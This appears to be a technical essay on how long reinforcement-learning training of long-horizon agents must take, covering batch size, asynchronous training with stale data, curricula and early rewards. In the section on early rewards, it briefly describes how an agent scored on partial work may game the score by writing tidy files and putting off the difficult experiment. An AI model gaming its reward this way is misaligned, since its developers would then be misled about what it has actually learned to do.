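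Cotra's assumption is about the cost of training and doesn't imply that training takes longer. If all the extra data goes into larger batches, a developer with enough chips needs no more updates than before. The digit task leaves out much of what makes real tasks hard. The agent's labels don't affect which digits come next, so it never has to explore, and it doesn't need easier tasks to get started. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that Hilton and colleagues, like others before them, did not check whether their fitted laws could predict new results.

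### Batch size in language-model training

The clearest measurements on a large language model come from *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, a Tencent paper by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). They used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each problem and up to 16,000 tokens per response. They varied the number of problems (prompts) per update from 64 to 4,096 while keeping the hardware fixed, and scored the models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

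They increased the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

learning rate = 10⁻⁶ × √(prompts/128).

Quadrupling the number of prompts per batch therefore doubled the learning rate. With this rule, the model learned about the same amount per response at every batch size from 64 to 1,024 prompts, but not at 2,048. The table shows what each run needed to reach an average score of 77%.

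| Prompts per update | Updates | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts cut training time by 29%, because chips generate text more efficiently when they work on many responses at once. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate meant that the model needed 67% more responses and took 42% longer to train.

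With a fixed number of chips, the best batch size in this experiment is 1,024 prompts. For a developer who can buy more chips, the updates column matters most, and it keeps falling as the batch grows, even after learning per response gets worse. The model needed only six updates with 4,096 prompts per batch. With 128 prompts, each update took about six minutes. If 32 times as many chips kept the update time at six minutes for the batch of 4,096, training would take 36 minutes instead of almost 12 hours, but would use 60% more responses than with batches of 128. Real clusters don't scale that well, but the example shows how much time a larger batch might save.

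The experiment doesn't show the minimum number of updates, because doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts halved the number again. The counts are also rough, because the researchers tested each model only at intervals, and a model may have reached 77% some time before the test that showed it.

Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, found that larger batches carry a penalty sooner. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights. As is common, they used each set of the model's responses for several updates, splitting it into eight parts and making one update from each. With this method, training waits for new responses once per round (a set of attempts made at the same time) rather than once per update.

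With eight times as many responses per round (4,096 instead of 512), the model needed 40% more responses in total at the lowest learning rate tested and 134% more at the highest. The number of rounds still fell by a factor of 3.4 to 5.7. Even with only one update per round, the larger batch needed 20–45% more responses, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues saw no clear penalty for batch sizes in this range.

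Li, Quan and colleagues attribute the penalty to overshooting, because the square-root rule increases the step size as batches grow. They estimated critical batch sizes between about 2,000 and 9,000 responses, depending on the learning rate, whereas the noise scale was above 60,000. Most of each gradient was therefore still noise when larger batches began to waste responses. A better rule for setting the learning rate might raise the critical batch size.

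They also reduced the number of rounds by increasing the batch size partway through training. They used 512 responses per round for the first quarter of the run, then 4,096. The run took 66 rounds instead of the 192 it would have taken at 512 throughout, and its accuracy came close to that of the best fixed batch size.

In content moderation, the gains from larger batches levelled off early. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a detection score rose from 0.18 with batches of 128 to 0.85 with 2,048, then stayed at 0.85 with 4,096.

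### Agents that use a terminal

One task in the experiments by Wei and colleagues requires an agent to act, see what happens and act again, unlike mathematics problems and content moderation. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to carry out jobs by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt. Hidden tests scored the state of the computer at the end of each attempt. Every run had 200 updates, so the comparison shows how much extra attempts improve each update.

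The model's average score on two sets of test tasks was 18.0% before training. Training with GRPO raised it to 29.1% with 128 attempts per update, 32.9% with 512 and 38.9% with 2,048. On this task, running more attempts in parallel improved the score more over the same number of updates, and the gains had not levelled off at 2,048.

Wei and colleagues also trained agents with a critic, a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going. This spreads the credit over individual steps and reduces noise. With a critic, agents scored up to 33.8% using 128 attempts per update, slightly better than with GRPO using 512. At 2,048 attempts, the critic made no clear difference. This fits with noise being the main obstacle, since more attempts also reduce noise.

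HalfCheetah fits this explanation less well. With 200 actions per attempt, two of the three versions with a critic still beat GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update, about 16 times the measured noise scale. Noise may have been higher late in training, when it was not measured, or the critic may help in some other way.

The terminal tasks are longer than mathematics problems but still short. An average attempt had 26 to 30 turns, and the agent waited about 2.6 seconds per turn for the computer, or a little more than a minute in total. Wei and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of method and batch size. None of these language-model experiments used attempts that last for hours, so applying their results to tasks that take a working day or a month is a large extrapolation.

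### What could raise the minimum number of updates

A task might need more updates if an agent has to learn one skill before it can start learning the next. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it passes all ten stages of a task, and before training it passes each stage half the time. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so a batch of 100,000 attempts contains about 100 successes, and the agent can learn from all ten stages at the same time. But if the agent passes each stage only one time in ten, one attempt in 10 billion succeeds. Almost every batch then contains only failures, and the agent learns nothing from them because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group has the same score.

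No realistic batch size fixes this. The developer has to reward partial progress or start with easier tasks, so that the agent learns the early stages before the later ones. Each stage then needs its own updates, so the total number of updates is the sum across stages.

The experiments on mathematics could not have detected this effect, because the researchers removed the problems that would cause it. Li, Wang and colleagues dropped every problem that the model never solved. Wei and colleagues kept only problems that a similar model solved 20% to 80% of the time for their mathematics runs. This filtering is a sensible way to save computation, but it means that the low update counts apply to skills the model already partly has. Six updates may be enough to make a model more reliable at problems it sometimes solves, but far too few to teach it something new.

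The order in which an agent learns skills can matter even when it earns some reward from the start. An agent that usually breaks a program in its tenth step produces little data about how to continue from a working program. Once it stops breaking the program, it reaches new situations and makes new mistakes. A larger batch contains more examples of what the current model does, but few of the situations a better model would reach. A network may also learn its internal features in order, even when all the data is available from the beginning. OpenAI suggested that an image classifier first learns to detect edges and textures, and only later combines them into concepts such as cats and dogs.

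Task length is a poor guide to how many skills depend on one another. An agent that spends a month answering similar customer complaints repeats the same few skills, and if the only reward comes at the end of the month, the main problem is noise. But if the agent spends that month designing and selling a product, it may have to learn to build something that works before it can find out what customers want. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the delay between actions and rewards grows during training, as an agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. If so, attempts would also be longest in the later stages of training.

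To separate these effects, researchers could lengthen a task without adding new skills, then add skills that depend on earlier ones without lengthening the task. They would need to count updates in both cases at batch sizes far above the critical one. The result matters for how long training takes. If a stage takes six updates and each attempt lasts eight hours, an agent can learn it in two days. Fifty such stages in sequence would take 100 days, however many attempts run in parallel.

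## How long one attempt takes, and how far attempts and updates can overlap

Existing systems update a model while its attempts are still running, so the argument's second premise, that each update has to wait for full-length attempts at the task, is false if taken literally. In some experiments on mathematics problems, training on attempts from hundreds of updates earlier reduced accuracy little or not at all. Overlap still leaves a minimum training time, which is the original minimum divided by the number of updates that can happen during one attempt. Nobody knows how large that number can be for tasks that take hours or days.

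### Three measures of task length

Human working time is how long a skilled person would need for a task. METR's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes about half the time. An attempt can also be measured by the number of tokens the agent generates one after another, since it can't choose a token before it has chosen the previous ones. Elapsed time runs from the start of an attempt until it is scored, including every wait for a tool or an environment. Only elapsed time belongs in the formula for the minimum training time.

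Suppose a bug would take a programmer eight hours to fix. An agent fixes it by writing 46,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second and running a 90-second test suite 40 times. The writing takes just under eight minutes and the tests take an hour, so a task with an eight-hour horizon takes 68 minutes of elapsed time. If METR's horizon doubles, the elapsed time might double too, or it might hardly change because chips and tools have become faster.

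Published figures for real agents range from minutes to hours. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that running an agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, can take more than 100 minutes and over 80 exchanges with the environment. Gao and colleagues, who measured six-minute iterations with a small model, also describe a commercial run in which Alibaba used more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights on mathematics and software tasks. Responses reached 46,000 tokens, and the longest iteration took an hour and a half.

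Faster AI chips shorten only part of an attempt. In the bug example, chips ten times as fast would cut the writing to 46 seconds, but the attempt would still take about 61 minutes. Better ordinary processors could speed up the tests. Slow environment setup is also partly an engineering problem, and a company can fix much of it by spending money. Gao and colleagues found that setup sometimes took hundreds of seconds, mainly because many machines were downloading software at once or competing for the same disks. When environments failed, iterations took 40% longer on average, and setup accounted for 78% of the rollout time.

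More computing power can't speed up a cell culture that takes three days to grow, a customer who replies next week or an advertising campaign that needs a month of sales figures. It can help an AI research agent that trains a small model and waits for the result, but only until that experiment reaches its own serial limit. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) note in *PipelineRL* that with ample hardware, the speed of learning depends on how fast a model can generate one response and how long the environment takes to answer.

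### Waiting for the slowest attempt

A synchronous run can't compute an update until the slowest attempt in the batch ends. As the shorter attempts finish, the chips have less and less to do.

The wait can be much longer than a typical attempt. At every step of the Alibaba run, the longest response had five to nine times as many tokens as the average one. The largest number of exchanges with an environment was always more than 40 times the average.

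Adding chips hardly helps at this stage because each response has to be generated one token at a time. Piché and colleagues found that when a single H100 chip ran a 7-billion-weight model, its total output per second rose almost in proportion to the number of responses it generated at once, up to about 128. Moving half of a chip's 64 responses to a second chip therefore barely speeds up either half.

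Part of the waiting comes from poor scheduling. Some systems start each turn for all agents at the same time, so every agent has to wait for the slowest environment before moving on. Gao and colleagues let each attempt proceed independently. In a test with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, this made iterations 1.23 times as fast when the standard deviation of the delays was one second, and 2.27 times as fast when it was 10 seconds.

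They also started more attempts than they needed and stopped the rest once enough had finished, which made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast. This is a sensible way to deal with broken environments, but it's riskier when some tasks are longer than others, because the model would then learn mostly from the short ones.

GRPO adds another wait because it compares a group of attempts at the same task, so it can't use the group until the slowest attempt finishes. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a method that makes a single attempt at each task and compares its score with a critic's prediction. This shortened the wait and reduced the share of tokens generated by weights more than one update old.

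### Training while attempts are still running

Asynchronous training divides the chips into two groups that work at the same time, one generating attempts and the other computing updates. In the simplest version, the model trains on the previous batch of attempts while the next batch is under way, so the data is always one iteration old.

If new weights arrive during an attempt, a system can let the attempt finish with the old weights, which keeps part of the hardware on an outdated model. It can also pause the attempt, load the new weights and continue from the same point, producing a partial rollout that spans several versions of the model. Gao and colleagues' system, RollArt, does this and recomputes the model's internal record of the attempt so far with the new weights.

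Piché and colleagues load new weights into the generating model after every training update, even in the middle of a sentence. Generation pauses briefly, then continues with the next token. They keep the KV cache from the old weights because recomputing it made little difference in their tests. When a long response finishes, its first tokens may have come from a model dozens of updates older than the current one, which generated the last tokens.

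The table shows how much faster these systems trained a model to a given score than the alternatives.

| System | Compared with | Model and tasks | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipelineRL | Alternating between generating a batch and making 32 updates from it | 7 billion weights, mathematics | about 2 |
| RollArt | Synchronous training | 32 billion weights, mixed agent tasks | 2.05 |
| RollArt | Training one iteration behind | the same | 1.35 |
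| RollArt | AReaL, an asynchronous system that limits staleness less strictly | the same | 1.31 |

Piché and colleagues used 128 H100 chips, 48 for generating and 80 for training. Their factor of two is approximate because they imitated the older method with their own software and partly estimated its speed, rather than running it at full scale. Gao and colleagues also used 128 chips, but some of their gain comes from giving each kind of work to the type of chip that suits it best. Overlap alone, in the simple version that trains one iteration behind, made training 1.52 times as fast as synchronous training.

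These comparisons hold the number of chips fixed, so they mostly measure how much idle time a system can recover. In the six-minute iterations that Gao and colleagues timed, generating text took a little more than twice as long as computing the update. When the two times are that similar, even perfect overlap can't do much better than double the speed. When attempts take eight hours and updates take a minute, the possible gain is far larger and depends on how old the data can be.

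### A revised minimum

Staleness is the number of updates that have passed between the weights that began an attempt and the weights being trained on it. Suppose a company allows at most s updates from the start of an attempt up to and including the update that learns from it. (In synchronous training, s is 1. Papers that start counting at zero report a staleness one lower, which matters little for large values.)

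If an attempt takes eight hours and s is 8, eight updates have to spread over at least eight hours. Any faster, and the attempt would be too old by the time it finished. Updates can therefore happen no more than once an hour on average. In general,

elapsed time ≥ number of updates × duration of one attempt / s.

Piché and colleagues rearrange the same relation to calculate the greatest staleness in their system, which is the time needed to generate the longest response divided by the time per update, rounded up. Adding chips makes updates more frequent, so staleness rises. Once a company has enough hardware to reach the limit on s, buying more won't help.

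| Updates allowed per attempt (s) | 1,000 updates, 8-hour attempts | 1,000 updates, 30-day attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (synchronous) | 333 days | 82 years |
| 8 | 42 days | 10 years |
| 256 | 31 hours | 117 days |

With s at 256 and 8-hour attempts, updates can happen every 112 seconds. Computing an update took about 84 seconds in the iterations Gao and colleagues timed, so attempts of that length would hardly slow training. Month-long attempts would still seriously delay it. Taylor and Taylor expect that attempts lasting weeks would force training to wait again. This is right for small values of s, but with s at 256 and two-week attempts, 1,000 updates take 55 days.

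A company can't avoid the limit by training the same model on short tasks while a long attempt runs, because every update changes the weights, whichever task it came from. If short tasks produce an update every six minutes, an eight-hour attempt is 80 updates out of date when it ends. The company then has to train on the outdated attempt, discard it, or slow down the short-task training to keep the gap smaller.

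RollArt stops and discards any attempt that began more than a set number of model versions ago, and Gao and colleagues set that number to one. With that limit, an 8-hour attempt could finish only if iterations took at least four hours, and 1,000 iterations would take at least 167 days.

### How old an attempt can be

Developers often set low limits on how many versions old the data can be. Gao and colleagues compared limits of one and two versions, using a 32-billion-weight model and a mixture of agent tasks. With the looser limit, the model learned faster at first but took slightly longer to reach high scores. In a separate test, limits of up to six versions shortened iterations by a factor of at most 1.22. These results gave little reason to accept older data, but that might change with longer attempts, because a strict limit would then waste far more work.

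Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a somewhat higher limit of eight updates worked best when they used PipelineRL to train an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. The training chips had to wait whenever they got eight updates ahead of the chips generating responses. They kept this limit for their largest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours and about 7,400 updates. If each response had taken eight hours, that run would have needed at least 308 days.

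But eight was the best of the values they tried for responses that take minutes, not the point at which training fails. In a run by Piché and colleagues on a similar task, some tokens were more than 50,000 attempts old, or about 50 updates at their batch size of 1,024. Most tokens were much newer, so by a standard measure of how closely old data matches the current model, the run's data was about as fresh as in conventional training with eight updates per batch. Conventional training became slower and unstable at 32 updates per batch and broke down at 64.

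Other experiments found that even slightly stale data hurt training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. A correction for stale data raised accuracy at each number of updates but did not stop the decline.

The size of each update matters as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, 2026) trained two small Llama models (1 and 3 billion weights) on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO. They refreshed the weights used to generate responses every 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates. Some runs improved for a while and then lost most of their reward within a few updates.

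Whether a run collapsed depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. All runs with a product up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ were stable, and all those at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. The highest stable learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a refresh every 8 updates and 1 × 10⁻⁷ with a refresh every 16. Stability therefore depends roughly on how far the weights have moved since the attempt began.

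This is a serious problem for the revised minimum, which assumes that the number of updates stays the same as s grows. If attempts can be eight times as old only when each update is an eighth of the size, a model may need eight times as many updates, which would return the minimum to its original value. Song and colleagues did not count how many updates each learning rate needs to reach a given score, though they saw an 8-billion-weight model learn more gradually at the lowest rate. They also deliberately left out the corrections that other researchers use to make old data safer.

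### What goes wrong, and how to fix it

An old attempt shows what an earlier model would have done. To make up for this, the training program compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

r = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it.

It multiplies the token's effect on the update by r, so if the current model is twice as likely to choose the token, the token counts twice as much. Very large ratios would make updates erratic, so GRPO usually applies clipping, which ignores a token once r has moved outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction the update is pushing.

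With older data, more tokens fall outside the range. Zheng and colleagues trained models on responses that were always at least 256 updates old. In their largest model, clipping removed 1.22% of tokens over the whole run, compared with 0.05% for nearly fresh data. That share is small, but they found that clipping mostly affects tokens the model is uncertain about. Many are words such as "thus" or "verify" that introduce the next step in an argument, and a model often learns most from these choices. *BAPO* (2025) also reports more clipping, less stable training and a faster loss of variety in the model's responses with older data.

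Zheng and colleagues then switched clipping off. At first the model learned much faster from the old data, sometimes as fast as from fresh data, but it later collapsed. They concluded that old attempts still contain the information a model needs, and that standard GRPO wastes it.

The paper's own method, M2PO, removes far fewer tokens. It takes the logarithm of each ratio, squares it, and averages the results over the batch. If the average is above 0.04, M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until the average falls below 0.04. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics tests.

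| Model | GRPO, nearly fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

Training with M2PO roughly matched or beat training on fresh data with every model. It also did about as well on programming problems, where the model had 1.5 billion weights. Several other corrections broke down early at this staleness, including CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues chose for training at a limit of eight. Whether a model can learn from old attempts thus depends heavily on the algorithm, and a limit measured with one algorithm may not hold for another.

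In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) let responses become up to about 1,000 updates stale. They generated all the responses for 1,024 updates in one round, trained on them, and then generated the next set with the updated weights. This method took four rounds to complete 4,096 updates, while their standard GRPO runs, with four updates per round, took 1,024 rounds.

Tian and colleagues also traced the collapse to repeated training on failed responses. Each update makes a failed response's tokens less likely. After many updates, the current model would hardly ever write the beginning of that response, but GRPO keeps training on the rest of it. The model is then learning what to avoid in situations it no longer gets into, and these updates damage it. The solution is to skip a failed response once any of its tokens has become, for example, 10,000 times less likely than when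 the old model wrote it. This let them relax the clipping range to between 0 and 5.

On four of five models, this method matched or slightly beat standard GRPO in mathematics. On the fifth, it scored 48.2%, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. Training was 1.53 times as fast on average. A programming model that began at 8.2% reached 38.6% after 45.7 hours of training with this method, and 39.3% after 98.9 hours with standard GRPO. The method also worked when generation and training ran at the same time. The training chips then spent 0.6% of their time waiting for data, compared with 24.2% for GRPO with a limit of four updates.

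The savings would be far greater with long attempts. If each attempt took eight hours, 1,024 rounds would take 341 days and four rounds would take 32 hours, plus the time to compute the updates. With month-long attempts, four rounds would take four months instead of 84 years. For a given attempt length, the minimum training time therefore depends on the number of rounds, not the number of updates.

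### Whether long tasks allow the same overlap

All the evidence that training can tolerate high staleness comes from mathematics and programming problems with short responses. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens and Tian and colleagues up to 8,000. None of the attempts took hours to produce; they were old because the researchers stored them or used them for many updates. The agent tasks in RollArt are closer to long-horizon work, and even a limit of two versions slightly hurt training there. But Gao and colleagues trained with GRPO and did not try the corrections that helped so much elsewhere, so the low limit may be due to the algorithm rather than the tasks.

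Long attempts may become outdated faster than short ones. The current model's chance of reaching a given point in an old attempt, relative to the old model's chance, is the product of the ratios for all the tokens before it. Suppose the current model is 0.1% less likely to choose each token. This hardly matters after 100 tokens, but after 10,000 the current model is about 22,000 times less likely to have written the same text. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token, so it doesn't account for this compounding. A long attempt also has more chances to contain a token that triggers Tian and colleagues' safeguard, and their default version then discards the whole attempt, even if it took a week.

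Changing the weights during an attempt reduces the problem, since later tokens come from newer models. Piché and colleagues found that responses written while the weights were updated 32 times stayed much closer to the latest model than responses written entirely with the oldest weights. But an agent that receives better weights on the fifth day of a project still has to work with what its predecessor built in the first four. It can learn how to rescue a bad design, but finding out how a better design would have turned out requires a new attempt.

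When an agent has to learn skills in order, old attempts also contain nothing about stages that the earlier model never reached, and correcting the ratios can't supply that experience. Tian and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they varied the number of rounds for a 7-billion-weight mathematics model while keeping the number of updates at 4,096. The model scored 48.0% with four rounds, 46.1% with two and 45.7% with one. Standard GRPO, which used 1,024 rounds, scored 47.3%. The loss from using a single round was small, but the model had already been trained for mathematics and could solve many of the problems from the start.

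## Learning long tasks from shorter ones

Each new round of month-long attempts takes a month, however much stale data a training run can tolerate. A company could avoid most of that wait if a model learned to do month-long tasks by practising shorter ones. For many tasks, the evidence is against Premise 3, the claim that this is impossible. Training on short chains of mathematics problems improves results on longer chains, and agents have got better at 12-hour research tasks by training with much shorter time limits. These methods are weakest when a mistake shows up only near the end of a long task.

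### Chains of short problems

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds long problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, by using the answer to each question as a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A girl is saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and she needs another $5. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to two friends twice a week. The model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (1,040), and it receives a reward only for this last answer.

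They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights in five stages of 200 updates. The first stage used single questions, the second used chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table gives the percentage of chains the model solved after this curriculum, after three other training methods that used the same amount of computation, and after a curriculum that stopped at chains of three.

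| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

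Training on single questions hardly helped with chains. Training only on chains of five didn't help with those chains either, because the model solved so few at the start that almost no attempt earned a reward. The full curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, though only to 9.8%.

Before training, the model answered 82.8% of single questions. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-question chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier results, which single questions don't teach. This partly supports premise 3, but the model learned much of the extra skill from chains of only two or three questions.

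The training also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single questions. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% in propositional logic but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry. *h1* also gave models 128 tries at chains of six to eight questions. The curriculum-trained model solved more of them than the original, which suggests that it had learned something new as well as becoming more consistent. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a similar way to link existing problems for reinforcement learning.

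Training on full-length chains from the start would need a batch that grows exponentially with the number of steps, because so few attempts succeed. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the task, that the required batch grows linearly if a curriculum adds each step only once the model almost always gets the earlier ones right. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier skills as it learns later ones.

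A curriculum therefore replaces an impossibly large batch with a longer sequence of stages. For example, a company might make 100 synchronous updates at each of four task lengths, one, two, four and eight hours. That takes 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, whereas 100 updates on eight-hour tasks alone would take 33 days, if the model could learn from them at all. If the earlier stages reduced the last one to 20 updates, the curriculum would take 36 days. If the company could stop after the two-hour tasks, it would take 12.5 days.

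Large savings therefore depend on how well a model performs at lengths it has not practised. In *h1*, a curriculum that stopped at chains of three gave almost the same accuracy on chains of five as one that included chains of five. On chains of eight, which none of the models had practised, the best accuracy was 2.2%.

Experiments with agents also suggest that it helps to start with shorter attempts. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training a research agent with a low limit on tool-use turns, then raising the limit to 75. A run that allowed 75 turns from the start did about as well early on as one limited to 25, then got worse. But the limit can be too low. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-weight model scored about 17% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, after training with a limit of 10 steps, and about 60% with a limit of 30. Attempts longer than the tasks needed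 brought little further gain.

### Splitting an attempt into chunks

An agent that searches the web accumulates a long record of pages and search results, and generating each new token gets slower as that record grows. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that with 128,000 tokens of context, rollouts took more than 90% of each training step. Most of the rollout time went to generating text rather than waiting for tools. Raw tool results made up more than 70% of the tokens, although the model had usually put what it needed from them into its reasoning.

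The RC3 method splits each rollout into shorter chunks. At each boundary it keeps the original question, the agent's first plan and its last few turns of reasoning, and discards all the tool results. The agent gets its full context back after training. RC3 nearly matched training at 128,000 tokens and was about twice as fast.

The chunks still happen in sequence, so RC3 shortens an attempt but doesn't remove the wait for its result. RC3 saves little time when an agent spends most of the attempt waiting for something slow, such as a chemical assay.

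Training with less context than the agent will have later can also backfire. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate correct actions in 16-step table-processing tasks. In all three training runs, models trained on only the tables needed for the next step completed all 50 test tasks with that same limited view, but none when they could see every table. The problem depends on the task, since in a simulated science laboratory, training on the shorter view improved accuracy with both the shorter and the full view.

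A model can also learn to write its own summaries when its context fills up. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues) train this skill by including summaries in reinforcement learning. Summaries let an agent keep working on a task too long for its context, but they don't make its results arrive sooner.

Cutting attempts off is riskier than summarising them. *LexiHorizon* (2026) reports that reducing a search agent's context limit from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the share of attempts with a valid answer from 99.9% to 67.0%. The agent also began to write less and use its tools less during training.

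### Rewards before the end

If a training program can score unfinished work, it can stop an attempt early and still learn from it. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion weights to reproduce machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning. They stopped attempts at a time limit, such as two hours, and raised the limit in stages. A judge model scored the code written so far against a checklist. With 100 synchronous updates, a two-hour limit would reduce the minimum training time from 50 days to about eight.

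Liu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate records of long attempts, which they had cut into overlapping pieces. This raised its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with time limits then raised the score to 62.6. The model also improved at fixing software bugs and at machine-learning competitions. Most of the PaperBench gain came from imitation, and the records came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 69.8. A company training the world's strongest model would not have a stronger model to supply such records.

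Developers can also divide a task into subgoals. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, designed tasks with the same rules and reasoning but different numbers of required actions. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. Training became unstable on the longer tasks because the model succeeded less often and it was harder to tell which actions had helped.

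Two remedies made training more stable and improved results. One lets the agent take several actions in a turn, such as filling three cells at once. The other rewards parts of the task, such as completing one 3×3 box of the Sudoku. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study, lengthening the tasks again eventually made training collapse.

When a task has no natural subgoals, the early reward can come from a critic, as Taylor and Taylor recommend. In principle, a model could then start learning within the first hour of a month-long project. But the critic has to learn what a promising first hour looks like, which may require finished projects. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, warns that estimates like the critic's become less effective when an early decision has consequences only many turns later. Learning from final results also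 becomes less effective in that case.

Feedback on partial work can also reward the wrong thing. An agent scored on how its code looks after two hours may learn to write tidy files and put off the difficult experiment. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by training with a different judge from the one PaperBench uses, so the gain is unlikely to come only from learning what one judge rewards. But both judges use checklists and could miss the same flaws. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, names bias shared by training and test scores as a general risk in this field.

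Waiting for the final result makes rewards rare, and the newsletter Interconnects argues that training on rare rewards can change an agent's intermediate steps in undesirable ways that are hard to detect. It also notes that researchers once expected step-by-step rewards to work best in mathematics, but simpler methods that rewarded only the final answer worked better. Those answers arrive within minutes, however, and even an unreliable early score may be worth using when the final result takes months.

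### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The biggest savings would come from skills that work on tasks of any length. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training. WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), describes a model that trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve puzzles with 45. However, the models struggled with puzzles that required a technique they had not met in training.

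In some settings, this kind of transfer is guaranteed. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in a world without chance, an agent that acts optimally for every goal within some distance also does so for goals at any distance. The agent must choose its actions using a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance, since a long route consists of two shorter ones. Real projects rarely meet these conditions, because luck affects the results and nobody can measure the distance to the goal.

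Language models can fail at longer versions of a task even when each step is familiar. Nie and colleagues trained a model on four-step workflows, and it completed all 20 test tasks of that length. It completed only five of 20 tasks with eight steps and none with 16. When they showed the model only the tables relevant to the next step, it completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 tasks with 16 steps. The model had learned the individual steps, but it made mistakes as the tables accumulated. A good memory system might solve much of this problem, though the testing program in this experiment had information in advance about which tables were relevant.

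A task's length can affect how reliably a model does even the first steps. In an experiment in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a model repeatedly multiplied a number and added another to the result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but got the same steps right in only 573 when the task had 48. A model that is reliable on day-long tasks may therefore be less reliable on the first day of a month-long one.

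### The case for practising at full length

Some abilities, such as changing a strategy after months of bad results, may develop only over long periods. Taylor and Taylor describe KellyBench, in which agents build models to bet on a year of Premier League football using historical prices. Every leading model they tested lost money on average. Taylor and Taylor blame the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which involve less uncertainty and fewer competitors. If they are right, practice on short procedural tasks did not prepare the models for a long, open-ended one.

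But length may not be the main difficulty. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated company for 500 days. Even in a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. These benchmarks also show how agents can get feedback on a year's decisions without waiting a year. Simulation and historical data work well when the developer knows the rules or has good records, but Reed's objection about the unknown preferences of real customers still applies.

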